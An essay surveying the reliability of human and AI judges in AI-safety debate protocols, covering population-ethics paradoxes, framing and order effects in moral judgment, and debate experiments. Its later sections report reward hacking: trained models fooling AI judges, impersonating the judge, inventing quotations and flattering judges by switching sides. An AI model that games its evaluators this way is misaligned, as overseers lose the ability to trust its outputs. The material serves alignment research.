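
### Five conditions that cannot all hold

Population ethics compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and in their levels of welfare. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) proves that no ranking of populations by goodness can satisfy five conditions that are each hard to reject. The proof uses five populations, and each condition ranks one population against the next.

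| Population | Ranking | Condition, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A huge number of lives barely worth living | At least as good as 2 | Non-Elitism: one person's slight advantage is worth giving up to raise enough worse-off people to nearly the same level |
| 2. Some excellent lives, and a huge number barely worth living | At least as good as 3 | Weak Non-Sadism: for some number of terrible lives, adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them |
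| 3. The same excellent lives, and some terrible ones | At least as good as 4 | General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight gain for one person doesn't outweigh reducing enough other people from excellent lives to ones barely worth living |
| 4. Fewer excellent lives, and some barely worth living | At least as good as 5 | Weak Quality Addition: adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives and any number barely worth living |
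| 5. As many people as in 1, all equally well off and slightly better off than anyone in 1 | Better than 1 | Egalitarian Dominance: of two populations of the same size, a perfectly equal one is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other |

Some steps apply a condition repeatedly, and the fourth also relies on General Non-Extreme Priority. By transitivity, population 1 is at least as good as population 5, but in the last row, 5 is better than 1. Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false.

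This is a problem for the idealised account of correctness, under which a leaf's correct answer is the one the judge would give if she were informed and impartial. Such a judge might accept all five conditions. More facts wouldn't necessarily help her, because the theorem holds even for someone with complete information about everybody's welfare. Few kidney decisions affect who will be born, but many other public decisions do, including those on housing and climate.

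### Which judgment should go?

According to Nebel, the philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is a logical truth about comparatives. If one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the third can't be taller than the first. On Broome's view, the same is true of policies and "better". If he is right, at least one of Grace's three answers is false. But the cycle doesn't show which one, whereas the proof of "False" led Lean's developers to a particular bug.

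Temkin replies that "better than" may have a sense in which it is transitive by definition, but that another important relation between outcomes need not be transitive. Nebel, arguing against him without assuming transitivity, adds three years of ecstasy to each of the 26 outcomes and supposes that this is just enough to make A neutral. Some later outcome, such as D, is still bad. Anything worse than something bad must itself be bad. E seems worse than D, so E must be bad, and the same reasoning continues to Z. But A seems worse than Z, so A must be both bad and neutral. Anyone who accepts all the comparisons must therefore deny that whatever is worse than something bad is bad, or else claim that none of the outcomes is bad or that all of them are. Nebel thinks it more plausible that one of the comparisons is mistaken, and tentatively suggests that the argument resembles the ancient puzzle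 about how many grains make a heap.

Giving up transitivity would also weaken the protocol considerably, because Alice could no longer argue from two comparisons to a third. The judge would have to compare every pair directly, which for 100 policies means 4,950 comparisons. Even a complete set of answers might not determine what to do. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, points out that if the right act is the one whose outcome is at least as good as every alternative, then in a cycle every act is wrong. Some philosophers accept that such dilemmas exist. Arrhenius doubts it, because he thinks it should be logically possible to avoid doing wrong. He also shows that versions of the paradoxes arise even without transitivity.

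Huemer would keep transitivity and drop the weaker intuition. His main example uses three worlds. World A has a million people at welfare level 100. World A+ has the same people at 101, plus 99 million more at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. World Z has 100 million people, all at level 3. A+ seems better than A, because the original people gain and the new people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality. If both judgments are right, Z is better than A by transitivity. Derek Parfit, who discovered this kind of argument, called its conclusion the Repugnant Conclusion, and most philosophers reject it.

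Huemer accepts the conclusion. He suggests testing an intuition by asking whether it conflicts with firmer ones, whether some bias could explain it, whether several independent arguments count against it, whether it lacks support from other intuitions or a theory, and whether there is a natural explanation of the opposite view. The intuition that A is better than Z does badly on all five. People may prefer A because they imagine living in each world, and they are poor at grasping large numbers. If a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick were folded in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. Similar mistakes could explain why a hangnail for 33 million years doesn't seem so bad.

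This is a strong case against that one intuition, and it could help a protocol, which might treat leaves about enormous numbers as unreliable. But Huemer also suggests that the world with more total welfare is always better. As Arrhenius notes, that view violates Weak Quality Addition. It implies that a world with any number of people in torment would be better than a world of excellent lives if it also contained enough lives barely worth living. Arrhenius thinks this is much harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. Two careful people could therefore apply Huemer's tests to the five conditions and drop different ones. If the protocol has to be consistent, somebody must make another value judgment about which of the judge's answers to overrule.

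### When the parts don't determine the whole

Even a perfectly consistent judge might not be able to judge a policy by its parts. Li and colleagues need an aggregator that turns correct answers about the parts into the correct answer about the whole, and people must be able to check easily that it does. In the kidney case, people would have to accept that sub-claims (a), (b) and (c) together justify adopting the rule.

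Moral holists deny that the value of a whole is generally the sum of the values of its parts. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a whole can be worth more or less than that sum, and he called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that the appreciation of a beautiful object is worth far more than the object and mere awareness added together. In kidney policy, modest preferences for younger patients and for parents of young children might each be acceptable, but together they might leave childless people over 65 with almost no chance of a transplant, which could be unacceptable.

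Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) criticises the assumption that if a factor makes a difference in one pair of cases, it must make the same difference everywhere. Killing someone may usually be worse than letting them die, but perhaps not when they are an attacker and the killing is in self-defence. Likewise, Grace might give the kidney to a patient of 30 over an otherwise identical patient of 70, but choose the older patient if he had once donated a kidney to a stranger. Her first choice doesn't show how much age should count in the second case.

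Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* goes further. It holds that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but perhaps not if you stole it from a library. A long wait normally strengthens a patient's claim to a kidney, but it may not if he waited so long because he turned down several good offers.

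Economists can describe one kind of holism precisely, as a failure of separability. Broome's *Lessons from economics* calls a group *separable* if the ranking of outcomes for that group doesn't depend on how everyone else fares. Suppose a region can give patients at two hospitals an average of 10 years of life each, or give 8 years at the first and 13 at the second. It scores each option by adding up the averages for all its hospitals and subtracting three-tenths of the gap between the highest and the lowest. If patients at a third hospital get 10 years, the equal option scores 30 and the unequal one 29.5. If they get 13 years, the equal option scores 32.1 and the unequal one 32.5. Which option is better for the first two hospitals therefore depends on the third, although the region's judgments are consistent and transitive. Broome shows that theories that value equality divide into those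 on which every group is separable, which he calls prioritarian, and those on which some groups are not.

### A leaf for the combination

A defender of decomposition can add a leaf about how the parts combine, such as "Given that (a) and (b) are true, does the gain outweigh the loss?". Sub-claim (c) in the kidney case is already similar. Li and colleagues' definition allows such leaves, and because their aggregator also takes the claim itself as an input, it can combine the parts differently for different claims. So their mathematics doesn't rule out holism. The difficulty is that everyone has to agree on the aggregator in advance and be able to see that it works.

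A combining leaf helps most when only a few considerations affect one another. If ten considerations bear on a policy, there are 45 pairs of them and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Grace can't check all of these, but in a debate she doesn't need to. Alice claims that no combination changes the verdict, Bob names one that does, such as the preferences for younger patients and for parents, and Grace judges only that combination.

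For this to work, Bob must know which combination would change Grace's mind. If he doesn't, and only one of the 1,013 matters, he has about a one in a thousand chance of picking it at random. Alice's claim is true only if all 1,013 parts are true, so a single error would reverse it. Li and colleagues' protocol is designed for debaters who may not know which part is false, but it therefore lets Bob reject decompositions as sensitive as this one.

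If any fact might change how much the others count, as particularists think, the combining leaf has to include all the facts. Its question becomes, "Given everything in the file, should the region adopt the rule?" This is the original question, which was too large for Grace to answer, and the trusted base now includes her judgment of the whole case.

One test of whether a combining leaf has gone this far is whether someone who had not read the file could answer it. For the kidney rule, a page might be enough, listing the number of older patients who would miss a transplant, how long they would live on dialysis, and how many years the younger patients would gain. A national transplant policy might rest on thousands of pages. The debaters could summarise them for Grace, but Alice would leave out whatever weakened her case, and Bob would have to recognise which omissions mattered. If he restored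 every fact that might matter, Grace would soon have to read the file herself.

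## How much do wording and order change moral judgments?

Even if the debaters fit everything relevant onto one page, so that Grace never needs the file, her answer may depend on how they word the page. A *framing effect* is a change in someone's verdict between two descriptions that they would accept as equivalent if they compared them. For example, if 400 kidneys a year now go to patients over 65, a debater can tell Grace that 300 older patients a year will still get a kidney under the new rule, or equivalently, by subtraction, that 100 will no longer get one.

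"500 years of life gained" and "100 older patients turned away" describe different consequences of the rule, so they are not equivalent in this way. Someone who has heard only the first may be right to change her mind on hearing the second, because she has learned something. She would show a framing effect only if she already knew both figures and her answer still depended on which one the question mentioned.

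### Lives saved and lives lost

The standard example is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Some participants read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Programmes A and C are identical, as are B and D. Yet 72% of the first group chose A, and only 22% of the second group chose C.

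*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in all, that described the same options in terms of good or bad outcomes. The wording shifted answers by 0.50 standard deviations on average, less than half the size of the 1981 result. On a question that splits people evenly overall, a 0.50 shift would mean about 60% saying yes under one wording and 40% under the other.

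Even the average is probably too high. Small studies with weak results were unexpectedly rare, and results clustered at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some studies with weak results were never published. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to fill the gap, the average fell to 0.22, or about 54% against 46%. Whether lives were at stake and whether the participants were students made no significant difference.

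Some rewordings seem to change moral judgments very little. Many experiments use the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* tested framing with this dilemma on 1,040 people and found no significant difference in their choices. That sample should have been large enough to reveal a gap of 20 percentage points, but it could have missed a gap of 5. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) asked people to judge 15 scenarios, using the word "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and found small differences.

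Leaf (b), about age, can be reworded in another way, because the same rule can be described as an advantage for the young or a disadvantage for the old. *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*, a systematic review from 2025, collects experiments on this pair of descriptions. Its evidence is thinner, because an effect can count as "at least somewhat" consistent once two studies have predicted and found it, a threshold the review calls low.

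### The case that came before

Question order matters too. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, proposed that people change their minds only about acts they would normally accept, and only right after rejecting the act in another case. For example, most people would divert the trolley, but they become less willing to divert it if they have just refused to stop it by pushing a man into its path.

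*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) tested for the same effect in more realistic cases. Across five studies, 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training, decided pairs of invented court cases. In the first study, a hospital patient wants to end his life on the premises so that his organs can go to two people who will otherwise die, and the court must decide whether this would be lawful. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 61 of 98 participants granted the request if they saw his case first, but only 39 of 101 did if it followed an identical request from a patient with depression. Most participants refused the patient with depression in either order.

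The second study used two versions of a story in which shipwrecked sailors kill and eat a crewmate to survive. In one, the crew draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. In the other, two senior sailors kill the apprentice in his sleep. Participants judged the apprentice's killers more harshly after reading about the captain, rating the reasonableness of their defence 36.2 out of 100, compared with 51.5 when the apprentice's case came first. This differed from the 2012 pattern, because the ratings that shifted were those of the objectionable case, and they moved away from the ratings of the case before it. The share voting "guilty" also rose from 71% to 82%, though this could be chance. When asked, 61% of participants did not think the first case had influenced them.

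The change would be reasonable if the first case taught people something relevant to the second. For example, a patient with depression might make them think about recovery, which they then consider in the case of multiple sclerosis too. But when the researchers drew attention to such considerations directly, they could not reproduce the effect.

Order also affects factual judgments. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* cites a study in which physicians reached different diagnoses depending on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first. But a wrong diagnosis, unlike a wrong answer about age, may become apparent as the patient's illness develops.

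### Do philosophers do better?

Replacing ordinary judges with moral philosophers may not make the protocol less sensitive to order. Moral philosophers know these dilemmas well and have practised spotting irrelevant differences, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of about the same size in professional philosophers as in two comparison groups.

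Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tested whether expertise reduces such effects. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* compares 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one task, a version of the disease problem, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the problem mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%, so the wording affected the philosophers no less.

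Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took nearly twice as long on the disease problem, but the wording affected them as much as it affected the other participants. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing, or who said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected. On the trolley dilemmas, 26% of ethics specialists judged two contrasting cases morally equal when they saw them in one order, and 56% did so when they saw them in the other.

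This is strong evidence against choosing judges by their qualifications. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because most participants still spent little more than a minute on a question. One of the earlier findings also did not replicate. In 2012, the order of the cases changed which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards (62% against 46% for one well-known principle), but in 2015 it had no detectable effect on their endorsement of that principle.

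Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers seemed to have an advantage on one scenario, in which diverting a shark either "saves five swimmers" or "kills a fisherman". But the framing of the disease problem still swayed them, and Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can tell without testing which cases experts will handle better.

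### Four answers in five

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the meta-analysis, argues from such experiments that moral intuitions are too unreliable to accept without independent support, such as an argument. If people's answers change between equivalent descriptions, some of those answers must be mistaken. He is arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments need no such support. But leaves get no such support either, so his conclusion would also count against the protocol.

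Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that whether framing effects make intuitions unreliable depends on how often they change the answer. In one experiment, a man lies to sell a faulty car, either to a stranger or to a friend. Depending on which version came first, 88% or 66% of participants thought it worse to lie to the friend. From this 22-point gap, she concludes that a participant had a 22% chance of answering differently in the other order, and a 78% chance of giving the same answer.

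Her table has 30 statistically significant effects, and by this method an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, ranging from 60% to 96%. The remaining 20% is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is too high for a justified belief. She also suspects that puzzling dilemmas exaggerate the problem, since framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes.

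Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80% is the correct average of her table, but it doesn't show how many people would change their answers. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups is not the probability that a given person's answer depends on the frame, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the car experiment, 34% of people might have switched from yes to no while 12% switched from no to yes, which would also produce the 22-point gap. The true share of changed answers could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 46%. Demaree-Cotton also left out the disease problem because she held that choosing a programme is not the same as making a moral judgment. By her method, its figure would be 50%.

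Researchers have to ask the same people both versions of a question to find out how many change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

People also change their answers when the wording stays almost the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate the same six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, twice, six to eight days apart, changing only the characters' names. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% switched between "should" and "should not". Few of these changes seem to have been reasoned. People who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about a fifth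 of the reversals, and people who reversed an answer once were more likely to do so again in a third round.

Demaree-Cotton notes that an average of 20% could mean that everybody is swayed a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are always swayed. In the second case, a protocol could screen out the unsteady judges. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* offers some evidence against the second case, since 54% of people reversed at least one of their six answers, and most of those people reversed just one. Testing judges in advance would therefore mean asking them many questions, many times. According to the same study, the usual procedures for teaching AI systems what people value almost always involve asking only once.

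### From a changed answer to a wrong verdict

Demaree-Cotton may well be right that 80% is good enough for holding a belief provisionally. A trusted base needs to be better than that.

Suppose 20% of leaves *flip*, meaning the judge answers yes under one wording and no under an equivalent one, and one of the two answers is correct. If we pick the wording at random, she gets half of these leaves wrong, or 10% of all leaves. Repeating the question with new random wordings doesn't help, because a majority vote on a leaf that flips is still wrong half the time.

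However, one of the debaters chooses the leaf where a debate ends. Suppose Alice defends a true claim that rests on ten leaves, and Bob can win by getting the judge to reject any one of them. If each leaf has an independent 20% chance of flipping, the chance that at least one flips is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The table gives the chance that the judge wrongly rejects Alice's claim, assuming Bob can recognise a leaf that flips.

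| Share of leaves that flip | Chance picks the leaf and the wording | Bob picks the leaf, chance picks the wording | Bob picks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 5% | 33% | 65% |
| 20% | 10% | 45% | 89% |

Alice can similarly defend a false claim by choosing a decomposition whose only false part is a leaf that flips. Neither of them needs to lie or be especially eloquent. In amplification there is no attacker, but the expert has to answer all ten leaves, and with random wording and 20% flipping she would get at least one wrong 65% of the time.

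Having a neutral author write the questions instead of the debaters would therefore halve the damage, but the debaters would still gain a considerable advantage from choosing the leaf. A neutral author could put both outcomes in one question ("300 will still get a kidney and 100 will not"), although someone would still have to decide which comes first. Using a different judge for each leaf, one who has decided no earlier cases, would partly remedy order effects. But she would still have to read the debate, and any example in it may influence her as an earlier case would.

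### Two wordings for every leaf

A more direct remedy is to ask each leaf question in several equivalent wordings and accept the answer only if it stays the same. This would catch many flips, but it is harder to do than it sounds.

A judge who answers both versions in one sitting will look more consistent than she is. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants answered a second problem of the same type with the opposite wording, their choices moved towards what people had chosen under the first wording. The judge's two answers might agree only because she matched the second to the first, and a debater who controlled the order would control both. Waiting a week between versions would weaken her memory of the first, but the protocol would also discard about one leaf in seven even if the wording made no difference, going by the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint.

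The alternative is to give each wording to a different group of people. An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 40% requires roughly 100 people per group. For a gap between 54% and 46%, which is nearer the corrected average, it requires roughly 600. A debate that used to require one human answer would then require about 1,200 to test a single pair of wordings.

Somebody also has to decide which wordings are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel argues that even the two versions of the disease problem are not, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it is sensible to take the safe option in the first case and to gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, since the pattern should then have been the same whichever problem came first, and experts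 should know that the numbers are exact. Adding "exactly" to the numbers would be an easy precaution.

For other pairs of wordings, it is more contentious whether the difference is morally relevant. In one dilemma, somebody can save several people by shooting one. Of the non-philosophers asked, 19% thought that "you" would be obliged to shoot, and 53% thought that "Jim" would. Sinnott-Armstrong treats the change of person as morally irrelevant, while Demaree-Cotton is highly sceptical, because readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. Whether it matters who acts is itself a value-laden question, so checking the leaf judgments requires another leaf judgment. The choice of moral term can also cause problems. *It's not right but it's permitted* points out that researchers use "right", "permissible" and "appropriate" interchangeably, although the evidence that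 people treat them alike is mixed.

Letting the debaters decide which rewordings are equivalent wouldn't work, because a debater who would lose if the answer were stable would propose a slightly loaded rewording and insist it was equivalent, or reject a fair one. The safest rule would allow only rewordings that follow by arithmetic or logic, which a computer could check. It would cover "300 will, 100 won't" but probably not a change from "an advantage for the young" to "a disadvantage for the old".

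The leaves that passed would mostly be the easier ones. In the stability study, only 8% of answers reversed on whether to sacrifice a healthy person for his organs, compared with 20% on the least stable dilemma. Stability doesn't make an answer correct, since a judge with a firm prejudice against older people would pass every time. But questions about which considerations matter at all may get fairly stable answers. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect which features of a case people considered morally relevant. Judges might therefore consistently say that age is relevant, or that it isn't, and still waver over whether 500 years of life for younger patients are worth 100 transplants lost to older ones. The region needs an answer to that second question before it can adopt the rule.

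The protocol would also need a rule for debates that end at a leaf with no stable answer. If Alice loses such debates, Bob can defeat a true claim by finding one wording that changes the judge's mind. If Bob loses them, Alice can protect a false claim by resting it on a question that the judge cannot answer consistently.

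## Can debaters win by exploiting the judge?

A debater controls the wording of the last question and also speaks to the judge before she answers it. He can flatter her, overwhelm her with detail, or tell her about one patient picked from thousands. The usual reply is that his opponent can expose the trick. Several experiments have now tested this on people, but nearly all of them use factual questions with known answers, because the judges' accuracy could not be measured otherwise. They are therefore only indirect evidence about leaf (b), which concerns age.

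In an early experiment of this kind, people answered questions about a story they could not read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two human experts and 74% of the time after talking to a single expert (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*).

### Accusing the innocent

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates from four detective stories. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each spoke three times, first to lay out the facts that suited its case, then to make its accusation, and finally to reply to the other side. Neither could invent evidence.

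Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They tried four devices: *anchoring* (people lean on whatever they hear first), length, logical fallacies such as the false dilemma, and technical jargon. In half of the rewritten debates the culprit's accuser used the device, and in the other half the innocent suspect's accuser did. This produced 64 rewritten debates alongside the 4 originals. In the final sample, 369 people each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

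The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. In a case that would otherwise split judges evenly, the side using a device would win about 59% of the time. Estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. Only about five people judged each rewritten debate, so the experiment could show that the devices work overall but not which ones do.

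The figure could overstate or understate the effect in a real protocol. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so average rhetoric would probably have less effect. But the rhetoric came from a prompt and wasn't tailored to the judge, so a system trained over many rounds to win might do much better.

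Speaking order seemed to matter about as much as length did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order in every version, so this compares two stories with two others, and the stories in which the accuser spoke second may just have been harder.

Spotting the trick may help judges resist it. The 30% of judges who could say afterwards which side had used a device picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they were asked after giving their verdict, and people may find it easier to call a side biased once they have rejected it. Judges whose written explanations dwelt on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others, which may be a more useful clue. However, there is no physical evidence on a value question such as whether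 age may count.

### What an opponent adds

Researchers usually test what an opponent adds by comparing debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, correct or not.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The questions came from 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each judge gave an answer, questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing a randomly chosen side, and then answered again.

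*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The experiments covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the judges began with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a more specific claim, in turns of at most 100 words.

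| Study | Judges | Help they received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | Lone adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | Lone adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single judges | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
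| Carro and colleagues | Single judges | Lone adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped the mainstream judges and the sceptics by the same seven points or so. The two groups differed in how they responded to a lone adviser, who made the mainstream judges worse. (The "15.2%" in the summary of Rahman and colleagues' paper is the gap between debate and adviser at the end, not the improvement that debate produced.)

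The case closest to manipulation is one in which a judge starts with the right answer and a lone adviser argues for the wrong one. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges in this position kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Having an opponent challenge the adviser helped. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of sessions with a lone adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

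This is evidence for debate, though the protection is partial. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after hearing both sides. The experiments also favour the honest side in a way that a debate over (b) might not, because when one side misstates what a scientific paper found, the other can quote the paper.

### Juries

A debater who knows one judge's weaknesses might not fool several judges at once. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who argue that diverse juries could limit the harm from judges' systematic errors.

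Voting produced the best results in the human experiments. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups after a debate, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%, from 45.8% before the debate. But individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after.

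Weighting verdicts by the judge's confidence works for factual questions because more confident judges are somewhat more likely to be right. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right three times in four, but they made up only 28% of the total. But on a value question, such as whether a decision may take age into account, the most confident judges may be the most prejudiced.

Carro and colleagues also tested juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. They prompted some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one. When the copies discussed the case without having to agree, those in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time and those in the majority 8.2%. Minority copies with the true belief gave up the right answer more often (25.8%) than minority copies with the false belief adopted it (17.7%). Juries of different models reversed this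 pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed juries from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed juries also had varied personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

A jury on (b) would face the same pull towards the majority, and no one could say that the majority was wrong. The safest lesson is that jurors should vote separately after the debate and should not have to reach a consensus. In the three-copy panels, reaching a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

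Debate helped AI judges less than it helped people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. This agrees with *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which human judges outperformed AI judges under every protocol. The gap matters because developers would probably use AI judges for most of the training, as human judges are slow and expensive.

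### What training does to a debater

In all of these experiments the debaters followed instructions, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters to win. This training can lead to *judge hacking*, in which a system learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

Models can quickly learn to exploit a judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, without any opponent, and rewarded them when a fixed AI judge thought their answers were correct. After 150 steps of training, the share of one model's answers to unseen problems that its judge accepted had risen from 57% to 91%, while the share that were actually correct had fallen from 33% to 25%. A stronger judge accepted a fluent solution whose only error was in the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. In general, the better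 a judge initially was at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less the model learned to fool it.

Debate can make a model slower to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on harder mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on an AI judge's verdicts.) In the version without a critic, the Google model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. The Google model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic.

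When Alice trained against Bob, a critic who gained whatever reward she lost, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as it had been at the start, and Alice's accuracy held up. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. This stability matters more than the two-point gain over training without Bob, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

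But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of his criticisms, the criticisms kept getting longer and he won almost every time. The researchers think hacking is probably the default outcome of training with debate unless the designers restrict the players, so they capped criticisms at between 50 and 150 words. Even then, when they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and put his accusations in capitals. Letting Alice reply repaired much of the damage.

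Two smaller findings are worrying for honest debate. Under one set of instructions, Bob was supposed to admit when Alice was right, but he was rewarded only when she lost, and by the end of training he rarely admitted it. When Bob was instead rewarded, based on the answer key, for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side it favoured, he learned only slowly, whereas pointing out flaws, real or not, was easier.

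In a parallel experiment, Wells and colleagues found that Alice's accuracy rose but judge hacking got worse. The two experiments are hard to compare because Wells and colleagues used easier problems and limited how much their model could reason.

Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgments may behave differently, because a persuasive or flattering argument is harder to tell from a sound one when there is no objective answer to check it against. They could detect the hacking only because they had an answer key that they kept out of training. Without such a key, a rising win rate for a system trained on (b) would not show whether its arguments had improved or it had learned what works on tired judges.

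### Debates about right and wrong

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates on questions without an answer key, including moral dilemmas and disputed matters such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The study started with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which all four debater models gave stable answers when the questions were reworded. The models debated each other in every pairing, with a weaker model as judge.

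The judge usually reached the same verdict on a given question no matter who argued. It gave its usual verdict 84.5% of the time in debates where both sides spoke at once, and 77.7% of the time with a lone adviser. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. The debaters could rarely change the judge's mind, which is reassuring about manipulation but means the judge can't have learned much. The questions that survived the screening were also probably the easier ones.

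The debaters did try to please the judge. Before each debate, Carro and colleagues let a model choose which side to argue and described the judge to it as someone likely to disagree with its own view. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, might be told that its judge was vindictive and inclined to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that suited such a judge, but they rarely switched when they were given no description.

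The models won more often when they argued for their own views, which Carro and colleagues take as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared the debaters' moral views, so debaters arguing for their own views were defending what the judge already believed. A separate model, which compared single arguments without knowing the debaters' views, rated the arguments that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

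The evidence on human judges comes from studies of advice rather than debate. In an early study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people one of ChatGPT's answers to a trolley dilemma and then asked for their own. ChatGPT had sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Readers moved towards whichever answer they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

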